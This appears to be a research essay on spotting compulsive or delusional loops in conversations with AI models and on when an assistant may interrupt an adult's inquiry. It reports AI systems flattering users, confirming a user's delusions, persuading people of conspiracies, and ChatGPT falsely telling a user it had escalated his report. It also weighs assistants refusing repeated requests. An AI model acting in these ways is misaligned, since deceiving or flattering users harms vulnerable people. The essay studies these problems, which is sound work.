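Through the API, GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for bad behaviour as it did in the app, and it suggested outside help about one-fortieth as often, but GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. Testing only the API would therefore have exaggerated the difference between the two models. GPT-5 was still an improvement in the app, where GPT-4o scored three times as high for bad behaviour. However, GPT-5 averaged almost one point of sycophancy per turn and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back.

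In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different times. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is better for someone whose beliefs are escalating. A test that stops after a few turns can miss this difference and rank the worse assistant higher.

The team compared its October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with those from a similar test in August. Bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one in August, and by October the ratio had reversed, though the model's name was the same. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. But a company can change how hard its system pushes users within weeks, without telling anyone, and any explanation based on that push has to allow for such changes.

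The study was small, and the two graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on overall scores). The researchers used temporary chats, which have no memory of earlier ones, and each lasted 20 turns, far fewer than Brooks had. The simulated user also behaved unrealistically. At one point it claimed to be in an ambulance and then in hospital, while still typing, and GPT-5 went along with it.

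### When talking to an AI weakens a false belief

Conversations with an AI can also lead people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, while people who discussed an unrelated topic changed very little. The effect was just as large two months later and occurred even in people who said the theory was important to who they were. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

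Later experiments explored why this worked. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) found that the AI lost its effect when it was told to persuade people without facts. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. So the evidence seems to have mattered more than trust in machines. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that one-sided facts change political attitudes more than validation does.

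But evidence can also mislead. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version did nearly as well. People also rated the AI more favourably when it promoted the conspiracy. GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. A corrective conversation afterwards also undid the false beliefs.

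Length alone doesn't separate the helpful conversations from the harmful ones, since both were short. Disagreeing with the user isn't enough either, because an AI that always argues against conspiracy theories would mislead people about the real ones. In the 2024 experiment, the AI did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had actually happened. As with sycophancy, the most important question is whether the replies would have changed if the facts had been different. Brooks's chatbot would apparently have confirmed almost any theory he brought to it. The AI in the 2024 experiment had to answer a person's reasons with true statements, and there are usually plenty of those when the theory is false.

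This is harder to maintain in a long conversation. In the experiments, the AI had no earlier praise to stay consistent with, and people didn't have several weeks to steer it towards agreement. That may be why Gemini was useful to Brooks when he consulted it in a new chat but useless when it was given his existing conversation.

The people in the two studies also differed. Costello and colleagues recruited members of the public with ordinary levels of conspiracy belief, while many of the people in Moore's study had built their lives around a delusion, often one about the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that just contradicting a delusion often fails. Nobody has yet shown that three rounds of good evidence would help someone who has spent 300 hours with an assistant that agrees with them.

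## Telling a loop from deep inquiry in a transcript

An assistant has only the transcript, the times of the messages and sometimes notes from earlier conversations, so it can't see whether someone is frightened or could easily stop. At least eight signals in this material could help distinguish a loop from an inquiry, but each is absent from some loops and appears in some inquiries.

### Asking the same thing again

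The most direct sign of a loop is a question that the user repeats after an adequate answer. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that conduct online medical consultations, counts a question from the AI doctor as redundant only if the patient gave a clear answer about the same fact in an earlier turn and has since said nothing that could change it. The same rule could apply to a user's questions to an assistant.

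The condition about new information is the hard part, because the accountant in conversation A adds some detail nearly every time. *SCOPE* (2026) includes instructions for deciding whether a user has raised one unresolved request at least three times. Rewording the request or adding urgency or personal context counts as repeating it, but a message that changes the underlying problem doesn't. By that standard, the twitch's move to the other leg is probably a repeat and a dragging foot is not, though a program needs some medical knowledge to distinguish the two.

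A cheaper method compares wording. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, searched about 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations on money and health for repeated prompts. (This is a different Wang from the author of the Leiden thesis.) Their program reduces each prompt to its main words and compares it with every earlier prompt in the conversation. The similarity score is the largest of three numbers:

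- how closely the two strings of characters match, from 0 to 1
- the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two prompts together
- 0.85 times the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter prompt.

A score of 0.72 or more counts as a repetition. Suppose the nurse in conversation C asks "Is blame ever fair?" and later "Is blame ever fair if a tumour changed what the patient wanted?" The second question contains every word of the first, so it scores at least 0.85 and counts as a repetition, although it is a much better question. The accountant's "What are the odds, as a number?" shares no main words with "Does a twitch mean ALS?", so the program misses the repetition.

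Programs can also compare meanings by turning each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. This method could catch the question about odds if the program included the previous message for context, but it would make the nurse's problem worse because nearly everything the nurse writes is about blame.

Wang and colleagues think repetition often means that the answer didn't resolve the request, and they don't treat it as a sign of compulsion. In the financial conversations they studied, the odds of a repeated prompt were about twice as high for complex research, and people trying to learn something also had more difficulty than those looking up a simple fact. A detector that relied on repetition alone would therefore tend to flag people who were thinking hard.

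### Evidence, claims and objections

A program could detect an absence of new evidence by using a language model to list every fact, source or argument that appears for the first time in each message. A count of new facts alone would miss the nurse's progress, which comes from reasoning, and a count of all new items would include the equations in conversation B, which aren't progress. The model therefore has to judge whether each new item could have changed the answer, which is much harder than recognizing that it is new.

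A program could look for escalating claims by having a model rate how much each message claims and checking whether the ratings rise. The bus driver's ratings would rise steeply as the claims moved from the speed of light to the origin of the universe. But good theories also expand, as Newton's account of falling objects did when it came to cover the Moon and the tides, passing tests along the way. The program would therefore have to look for such tests too.

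To detect rejected counter-evidence, the program finds each objection and checks whether someone answers it, changes the claim or dismisses it. It has to read both sides of the conversation because the assistant may be the one dismissing objections, as it did twice when the driver raised a doubt. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* has a label for chatbots that explain away counter-evidence, but none for users who do the same. This signal fails when nobody raises an objection, which is likely with a sycophantic assistant. It can also mislead, since some objections deserve to be dismissed.

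### Hours, and what people say about themselves

Hours spent and time of night are easy to compute from timestamps but hard to interpret. The user may be a nurse who works night shifts, or a person with insomnia who is happily reading philosophy at three in the morning. Timestamps are more informative when combined with what the user writes. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), OpenAI planned to detect users who express feelings of invincibility after going without sleep.

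Some people say outright that they want to stop or that asking doesn't help. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) includes a test scenario about a teacher who has found a lump near her collarbone. She already has an appointment and says that reassurance helps "for maybe twelve minutes". Sharma and colleagues found real conversations in which people consulted Claude from 40 to more than 300 times and kept returning despite saying they meant to act independently. Such statements are the best evidence of compulsion because, unlike repetition alone, they show that the person has difficulty stopping. But they are easy to miss, and not everyone makes them. The accountant never does, and the driver doesn't want to stop. They are also easy to misread, since "I must stop this and go to bed" may only mean that it is late.

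The table applies all eight signals to the three conversations.

| Signal | A: accountant | B: driver | C: nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question after an adequate answer | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Similar wording or meaning | Strong | Weak, as the topic keeps growing | Fairly strong |
| No new evidence or arguments | Strong | Strong | Absent |
| Credence drifting one way | Absent, as it falls and returns | Strong | Slight |
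| Escalating claims | Absent | Strong | Absent |
| Rejected counter-evidence | Weak | Strong, mostly by the assistant | Absent |
| Late or long hours | Strong | Probable | Weak |
| Says they want to stop | Absent | Absent | Absent |

A lack of new evidence or arguments is the only signal that clearly fits both kinds of loop and not deep inquiry. A program that added up all the signals would blur these two very different loops. It would do better to search separately for questions that repeat without changing and for theories that grow without being tested.

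### The Martingale Score

Credence drift has the most developed measure. As the earlier proof showed, a rational person can't predict which way their credence will move on average. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test of how language models reason. They took a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning, on many questions, and fitted the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × belief before + error.

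The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. It should be about zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means the model tends to move towards whatever it already believed, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 changes on average by 0.08 more than one that starts at 0.1.

The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and on decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and scored the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The scores averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. In forecasting, more predictable changes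 in belief were associated with less accurate answers, but the study didn't establish the same link for papers.

He and colleagues leave people's conversations with AI to future work, and the score doesn't transfer easily to them. The table below applies the score to sequences of credences invented to fit the three conversations.

| Person | Credences over time | Martingale Score | Average change |
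|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.3, 0.05, 0.3, 0.05, 0.3 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Driver | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.85, 0.95 | −0.1 | +0.17 |
| Nurse | 0.9, 0.82, 0.86, 0.74, 0.78, 0.65 | −0.6 | −0.05 |

None of the scores is positive, so none of the three people counts as entrenched. The driver began with a low credence and moved away from it, which is the opposite of entrenchment. This drift shows up only in the average change. The accountant's score is far from zero because each credence perfectly predicts the next change. The nurse's score looks worse than the driver's, but it is mostly noise because it is based on only five changes.

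To use the measure on people, researchers would therefore have to test the average change as well as the slope. They would also need far more data, since each of He and colleagues' comparisons used over 100 questions. One person rarely discusses that many with an assistant, so it makes more sense to pool data from many users and test whether a particular assistant tends to entrench them. The result would help a developer but wouldn't identify an individual case like the accountant's.

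Someone would also have to measure the credences, which people seldom state as numbers. Asking the accountant for the probability of ALS every few minutes could feed the compulsion. A model could infer the credences from the text, as GPT-4o did, but its errors would bias the result. If the model overestimates someone's first credence, the next change will look too low, and an underestimate has the opposite effect. Both errors push the slope downwards and can hide real entrenchment. GPT-4o's scores correlated with those of two human raters at 0.88 and 0.72, so some error of this kind is likely.

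### Why it is easier to tell when an AI agent is stuck

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also get stuck. A simple detector might count repeated actions, such as running the same failing command four times, or flag a step if more than 75% of its text overlaps with the step before. These rules are crude, but they work reasonably well when the agent has a clear goal that anyone can check. For example, if a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests, four identical commands and a failing test are good evidence that it is stuck.

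*Right On Q* (2026) uses a similarly strict definition of when a model is repeating itself. The same sentence, line or formula step has to appear about eight times in a row with only trivial changes, or the repetitive passage has to run to about 1,000 characters. Restating an argument in different words doesn't count, however unproductive it is. The definition is easy to apply, but it would exclude all eleven of the accountant's questions.

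*NeuReasoner* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case of a model that alternates between similar attempts without making progress. The researchers used GPT-5 to identify examples, then trained small networks to recognise this behaviour from the activity of certain neurons inside the model over the last two, four or eight steps. When a model is stuck, this activity tends to rise and fall at a regular rate, so the networks measure how much of the variation occurs at a single frequency. When they detect the pattern, the program inserts a marker that prompts the model to diagnose and correct the problem. The full system, which also handles other faults, improved results by up to 27% and cut the amount of text by 20% to 63%.

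The researchers tested it on mathematics, science and programming problems with known answers. The question of free will has no known answer, and an assistant can't observe the nurse's brain activity. Mistaken interruptions also matter less with a model. Interrupting a model that was about to succeed wastes some computing time, whereas interrupting the nurse may cause offense and end a good conversation.

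Clear goals don't remove every dispute. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defined pass and fail outcomes in advance for tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information. An agent that received a harmful request passed only if it refused. The researchers still acknowledged that people could interpret the purpose of some tasks differently. People have much more room to disagree about whether five months of conversation were worthwhile.

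### How well models label messages

Most of these signals depend on a language model to label messages. The best available check on such labels comes from the Stanford chat-log study, in which Gemini 3 agreed with the majority of three human raters on 77.9% of the sampled messages (Cohen's kappa = .566). Half of the sample consisted of messages that Gemini had marked as matching a code, and the other half was random.

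Kappa adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from how often each side says yes, then

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

The two published figures imply a chance agreement of about 49%. Gemini's agreement could have exceeded chance by at most 51 percentage points. It exceeded chance by 29, and 29/51 is about 0.57. Kappa is useful because accuracy can be misleadingly high when what you're looking for is rare. If 1 conversation in 200 is a loop, a program that labels every conversation "not a loop" is 99.5% accurate, but its kappa is zero.

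The human raters agreed with each other only moderately, with a multi-rater kappa of .613. So Gemini did almost as well as people, and much of the difficulty lies in the judgments themselves. By contrast, labels based on the strict definition in *Right On Q* reached a kappa of 0.88 on answers to competition mathematics problems.

The labels were also less reliable for some codes than for others. Two researchers checked every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 marked as violent. Gemini saw only the message it was labeling and the three before it, too few to reveal a loop that takes eleven questions to develop. The researchers say their tool is meant to describe conversations, not to detect delusional ones.

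A labelling model could read the whole transcript instead, but THE Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had found its safeguards less reliable as conversations grew longer. A separate model that only labels the transcript may be less influenced by it than the assistant, which has to continue the conversation.

### How common the problem is

Nobody has published a rate for loops as such. The closest figures concern more serious or more specific problems.

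| Who counted | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly users with possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Conversations with a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Conversations in which the user seemed severely vulnerable | About 0.3% |

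The first two figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which notes that they may change materially as the company's methods improve. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave no new rates in February but reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If the earlier rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show heightened attachment. These groups overlap, and many people in them may not be in a loop.

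The risk varies greatly by subject. Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate risk to beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% on health, but in under 1% on software. They could seldom tell whether harm followed. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate because people rarely come back to report it.

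Users' ratings don't reveal the problem either. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users rated risky conversations above average even when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, so a driver who still believes in the friction theory would probably give the assistant a thumbs-up. Approval fell well below average only when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted or made a moral judgment against their own values.

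### Why most alarms would be wrong

Suppose 1 conversation in 200 is a loop, and a detector flags 90% of loops (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of other conversations (its specificity). Out of 10,000 conversations, 50 are loops, and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,950, or about 498. So only about 8% of its roughly 543 alarms are correct.

OpenAI compares this problem to the one doctors face when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. It says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations.

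For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.5%, which seems unachievable given how much human raters disagree. It could instead run only where loops are more common. If 1 in 10 late-night conversations with several similar health questions were a loop, two thirds of the alarms there would be correct. Requiring a second signal to flag the conversation too would also help. If that signal were equally accurate and its errors were independent, the chance that a flagged conversation is a loop would rise from 8% to about 62%. But signals often share errors. The nurse's constant use of the word "blame" would wrongly trigger both a test for similar wording and a test for similar meaning.

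These numbers limit how strong the assistant's first response can be. If B is the benefit of responding to a real loop and C is the harm of responding to a productive inquiry, the response is worthwhile on average only if

0.083 × B > 0.917 × C,

so the benefit has to be at least 11 times the harm. Suggesting to the nurse that the conversation has become unhealthy would fail this test unless it did people in real loops an enormous amount of good. Asking what has changed since they last discussed the question could pass. The nurse can answer in a sentence and carry on, and the answer gives the assistant better evidence than the alarm did. At 62%, the benefit only has to be about 0.6 times the harm, so the assistant could reasonably be more direct.

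### Memory and privacy

If the accountant starts a new chat every night, each one may begin with what looks like a first request. Sharma and colleagues couldn't detect this repetition because they examined each conversation separately. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described updates meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time through "subtle or evolving cues".

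A longer record would also show whether an answer had helped. *Can I Trust My Body?* notes that an answer can reassure someone and still leave them wanting another check, and proposes tracking whether the concern returns in later episodes. It adds that the record has to distinguish reassurance-seeking from monitoring that is part of a care plan. For example, someone may ask about their blood pressure every evening because their doctor wants a daily reading.

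Memory also lets false alarms accumulate. If specificity is 95% and errors are independent, a person who has 20 ordinary conversations has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If the system saved every alarm as a fact about the user, most regular users would soon have a record of possible compulsion. Lampinen's experiments suggest that such notes could distort the assistant's judgment on unrelated subjects. It would be safer to save what happened, such as "asked about ALS on three nights, no new symptoms", and let the user see and delete it. That is still sensitive health information, and the accountant may not want it stored, even if the loop then goes unnoticed.

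Having employees check the alarms would be more intrusive, and they couldn't keep up. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustrative figure for one chatbot. At that scale, the detector in the example would produce about 5 million false alarms a day. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. Sharma and colleagues protected privacy by having models classify the conversations and summarise them in groups, so that no researcher read a user's messages without permission. That works for estimating how common a problem is, but an assistant can't use a summary of thousands of conversations to decide how to respond to one user.

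## When an assistant may interrupt an adult's inquiry

Even if an assistant knew for certain that the accountant in conversation A was in a loop, that would not settle whether it may interrupt. The accountant is an adult who asked about a twitch, not for advice on how to spend the night. Interrupting here means turning from the topic to how the conversation itself is going. The mildest way is to ask what has changed since the last time. A firmer way is to point out that the same question has come up eleven times, and the firmest is to decline to answer it again.

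### The case for interrupting

The argument for interrupting has four premises:

1. The person has stopped learning, and more of the same conversation is very unlikely to change that.
2. The activity harms them, or goes against what they want on reflection.
3. The assistant contributes to it.
4. A mild intervention would probably help.

The conclusion that the assistant may intervene mildly depends on the four premises and on a moral principle, that when all four hold, it is acceptable to risk annoying adults for their own good. Most objections are to that principle, but some of the premises are also doubtful.

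| Premise | A: accountant | B: driver | C: nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has stopped learning | Yes, by the later messages | Yes, as far as the theory goes | No |
| Harmed, or would object on reflection | Yes, through lost sleep and fear | Probably, though the driver is happy | No sign of either |
| Assistant contributes | Yes, with each new answer | Yes, with praise and equations | Yes, but to real progress |
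| Mild intervention would help | Plausible | Doubtful, if it is only a remark | No |

The premise about harm combines two tests that can have different results: whether the inquiry damages the person's life, and whether they would object to it on reflection. The accountant meets both, since they are losing sleep and would be glad never to think about ALS again. The bus driver may lose savings or a job, but enjoys the theory and would probably call it the best thing they have ever done. Claiming that the driver would object on reflection requires guessing what they would want if they knew that the assistant would have praised any theory. The guess is probably right, but such guesses have a bad history. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people who claim to know what someone's "real" self wants can use that claim to overrule everything the person actually says.

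The assistant's contribution is clearest in conversations like the driver's. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed over a million words of Allan Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him it was escalating the conversation for review inside OpenAI.

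An assistant that takes back false praise is correcting its own mistake. This doesn't interfere with the user's freedom, so the assistant needs no special permission to do it. The accountant's case is harder because the assistant's answers were true, and its only possible mistake was to keep giving them.

There is little evidence that a mild intervention would help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut undesirable replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The figure measures replies against the company's own standard and doesn't show whether the people who received them did better. Many people with OCD already know that asking is a compulsion, so telling them may achieve nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues' warning banners also didn't reliably change how users saw their own conduct.

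### May adults spend their time as they like?

Many people waste evenings watching television or arguing with strangers, and few people think a television should prompt viewers to reconsider. On this view, the accountant is entitled to decide how to spend the night.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a careful account of when this objection succeeds in *Harm to Self* (1986). He rejected hard paternalism, which protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices. When a choice mainly affects the person making it, soft paternalism allows others to interfere only if the choice isn't voluntary enough, or while they find out whether it is. Compulsion, exhaustion, strong emotion and false beliefs about what one is doing can all make a choice less voluntary.

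The second part of that rule comes from an example by John Stuart Mill. Someone is about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn them. A passer-by may seize them, because they presumably don't want to fall into the river. Once they know about the danger, they may decide for themselves whether to cross.

Under soft paternalism, the three conversations differ. The accountant is exhausted, frightened and perhaps compelled. The driver is alert and willing but falsely believes that an impartial source has endorsed the theory, so they resemble the person in Mill's example who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. The nurse knows what they are doing and wants to do it. A question such as "what has changed since you last asked?" fits Mill's example well, because it gives the person relevant information and may show whether they want to go on.

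But hardly anyone is fully rested, calm and well informed, so a determined paternalist could find a defect in almost any choice. Feinberg answered that the worse and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary a choice has to be before others should stand back. An assistant may therefore let a tired person waste an evening, but it should ask at least one difficult question about the driver's plan to resign and promote the theory.

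Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and a question in a chat is much milder than a fine, since the user can ignore it. But a single company's decision about when to interrupt affects hundreds of millions of people, and a user who thinks it unfair has no court to appeal to.

Developers have already shaped how an assistant continues a conversation through the answers they rewarded in training, so the objection is also wrong to assume that an assistant leaves people alone by continuing. In Wang's Leiden test, GPT-5.4 usually kept the exchange going with a question or an offer of more help. Leaving these out would restrict nobody. Since every reply influences the user somehow, this doesn't justify any particular interruption, but it does mean developers need a reason for having an assistant continue as well as for having it stop.

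### Interfering for the sake of someone's beliefs

Most paternalism is meant to protect people's health or safety. Alvin Goldman's article *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991) discussed interference meant to help people form true beliefs. For example, a judge can keep jurors from hearing about a defendant's earlier crimes because the jurors would probably give those crimes too much weight. The jurors know less, but may reach a more accurate verdict.

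Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defended the practice in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), defined it as interfering with another person's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to improve what they believe or understand. The main argument for it is that people overestimate their own reliability, so those who most need a corrective are unlikely to adopt one voluntarily, as in the driver's case.

Asking the user an open question hardly counts as epistemic paternalism, because it consults them. Covert measures do count, such as giving the accountant duller answers in the hope that they lose interest, or leaving out the rare cases in which ALS began with twitching alone. Ahlstrom-Vij would allow such interference only if other considerations, such as people's welfare, don't count against it, and if the evidence makes it very likely that some people will end up better informed and nobody worse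 informed. Hiding the rare cases fails that test because the accountant might be one of them. If they later found out, they would also have good reason to distrust the assistant's honest answers.

The comparison with a courtroom also favours openness. Judges exclude evidence under published rules, and both sides can argue about the exclusion. An assistant that quietly steered a conversation would offer neither safeguard. The person it steered would usually have the most at stake, whereas a mistaken verdict harms someone other than the jurors.

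### Diagnosis, insult and unorthodox ideas

An assistant has good reason never to say "this sounds like OCD" from repetition alone. It can't examine the user, and clinicians need more than a transcript to diagnose OCD or a delusion. If compulsive loops are rare, most of the conversations a detector flags would also be false alarms. But an assistant can respond to repetition without explaining its cause, just as a librarian who has fetched the same book four times can ask what the reader is looking for without forming a view of the reader's mental health.

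Even a tactful remark can insult someone or silence them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her fiancé and keeps saying so, but the fiancé's father dismisses this as female intuition. In a transcript, Marge would look like someone in a loop, repeating the same accusation with growing distress and little new evidence.

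An assistant could commit this injustice if it had absorbed prejudices from its training text. A user who mentions an OCD diagnosis is at particular risk. Doctors sometimes attribute a psychiatric patient's physical symptoms to the psychiatric condition, a mistake called diagnostic overshadowing. If the accountant had mentioned OCD in the first message, an assistant might treat the dragging foot as one more sign of anxiety. The same mistake made without prejudice wouldn't be testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, but the accountant would still miss the appointment with a neurologist.

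These dangers are a reason to respond to what the person has said before commenting on how often they have said it, but not to agree with everything. Fricker also considers people who are given too much credibility, and accepts that years of it can leave someone arrogant and closed to correction. The assistant in conversation B never took the driver seriously enough to look for a mistake.

A related fear is that assistants will treat unusual ideas as symptoms. Martha Mitchell, whose husband ran Richard Nixon's re-election campaign, told reporters in 1972 about wrongdoing by Nixon's people, and Nixon's allies spread the story that she was unstable. The Watergate investigations largely proved her right. Psychologists now use the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for cases in which a clinician mistakes a true but improbable story for a delusion. Worse, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents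 with "sluggish schizophrenia".

To avoid this, an assistant can respond to how someone handles an idea rather than how strange it is. The friction theory is no stranger than some accepted physics, but the driver has not tried to find out whether it is wrong. It would be just as fair to ask how an untested conventional theory could be wrong. In practice, assistants may hold unorthodox thinkers to a stricter standard, since few people who repeat a textbook view are asked how it could fail. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version of its published principles, endorsed people's freedom to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions". Refusing to discuss the theory would disregard that freedom, but an assistant can respect it and still ask the driver for a prediction.

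### Consent in advance

Many of these objections are much weaker if the person has asked to be interrupted. One afternoon, the accountant might tell the assistant, "If I ask about ALS again without a new symptom, don't answer. Remind me that I asked you to do this." Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. People in treatment for OCD sometimes make similar agreements with relatives about reassurance. The request is also evidence of what the person wants when they are calm, which a transcript usually lacks.

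In their constitution for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith call for more caution with instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than with instructions to behave more conservatively. A request to withhold reassurance is an instruction of the second kind, so this provides some support for honouring it.

The difficulty comes when the accountant writes at two in the morning, "Forget what I said this afternoon." If the assistant complies at once, the agreement is useless when the accountant needs it. If it refuses, software is enforcing a promise against the person who made it. One compromise would let the accountant cancel the agreement at any time, effective the next morning, and would exempt new symptoms. But this would work only for people who know they have a problem, and the driver would see no reason to sign up.

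### What developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI both want assistants to serve people's longer-term interests without taking over their decisions, but they give the assistant different amounts of discretion. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to avoid fostering reliance when it can "reasonably infer" that the reliance isn't in the person's interest, even if the person hasn't said so. They ask Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing, and suggest that it draw on what people already know about being good for one another. That standard counts against flattery and "enabling unhealthy patterns" as well as paternalism. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

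OpenAI is warier of such inferences. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revised Spec also covers how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to judge what someone wants. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of an angry email the user might later regret sending. The model may mention the possible regret and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made".

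The two approaches treat the first interruption in much the same way. They may differ when the accountant replies, "I know, just tell me again." The constitution seems to allow Claude to decline, since the accountant would not, on reflection, endorse this reliance, although it also tells Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives. OpenAI's emphasis on the user's actual decision favours answering. Newsroom America describes OpenAI's new guidance on supporting agency as a set of defaults, and Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override principles set at user level.

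Neither company has resolved the conflict between its aims. Askell and Carlsmith call the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one". They also suggest that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. The same could happen to a model trained to interrupt after a fixed number of questions. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

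Microsoft's draft code, published in September 2026, instead emphasizes human control. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide model development from 2027. It applies to the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of a task. Autonomy here belongs to the AI, whereas Anthropic uses the word for the user's right to decide. Ranking human control first doesn't settle what to do about a loop, because even if the assistant would stop as soon as it was told to, the accountant can't bring themselves to tell it.

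All three documents describe intended behavior. *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between developers' specifications and how their models behave, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may fall short of their specification.

### When interruption seems defensible

The arguments on both sides support interrupting under these conditions:

- The assistant has already given an adequate answer, and has checked the latest message for anything new.
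- It can point to something in the conversation, such as a repeated question or an untested claim, without guessing at the person's mental state.
- It interrupts openly, and the person can dismiss the interruption in a sentence and carry on.
- If they do, it doesn't raise the matter again unless the evidence or the stakes change.
- It declines to repeat an answer only if the person asked for that beforehand, or if there are strong signs both that they can't stop and that continuing is doing them serious harm.

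An assistant that has misled someone should correct itself whether or not these conditions hold.

The hardest disagreement is about the last condition when nobody has agreed to anything in advance. Suppose the accountant writes, "I know this is a compulsion and I know what you'll say. Say it anyway, so I can sleep." A soft paternalist can reply that compulsion makes a choice less than voluntary, and that the assistant takes nothing away by declining, since its last answer is still on the screen. A defender of autonomy can reply that this is an informed request for a true statement. On this view, the accountant has described their condition accurately and decided that sleep tonight matters more than recovery, as people with other chronic problems sometimes do. An experiment could show whether the twelfth answer makes the next night worse, but not whether the accountant's wish to recover should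 have any authority over their wish to sleep.

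## What an assistant can say and do

An assistant can try milder responses before refusing to give the accountant in conversation A a twelfth answer, if it may refuse at all. The table lists ten responses, from mildest to strongest.

| Response | How it could help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer once, plainly | The person learns what they need to know | They want certainty, which no true answer gives |
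| Say what is known and what would change it | They have a reason to wait for new evidence | They start checking for the warning sign |
| Ask what another answer would add | It becomes clearer whether they want a fact or a feeling | It sounds evasive |
| Turn from "why" to "how" | A practical step replaces a general verdict | It cuts off a "why" that deserves an answer |
| Propose a test or an outside reader | Evidence comes in from outside the conversation | For an anxious person, it is one more check |
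| Name the pattern | They can decide whether to go on with it | They already know, or feel ashamed |
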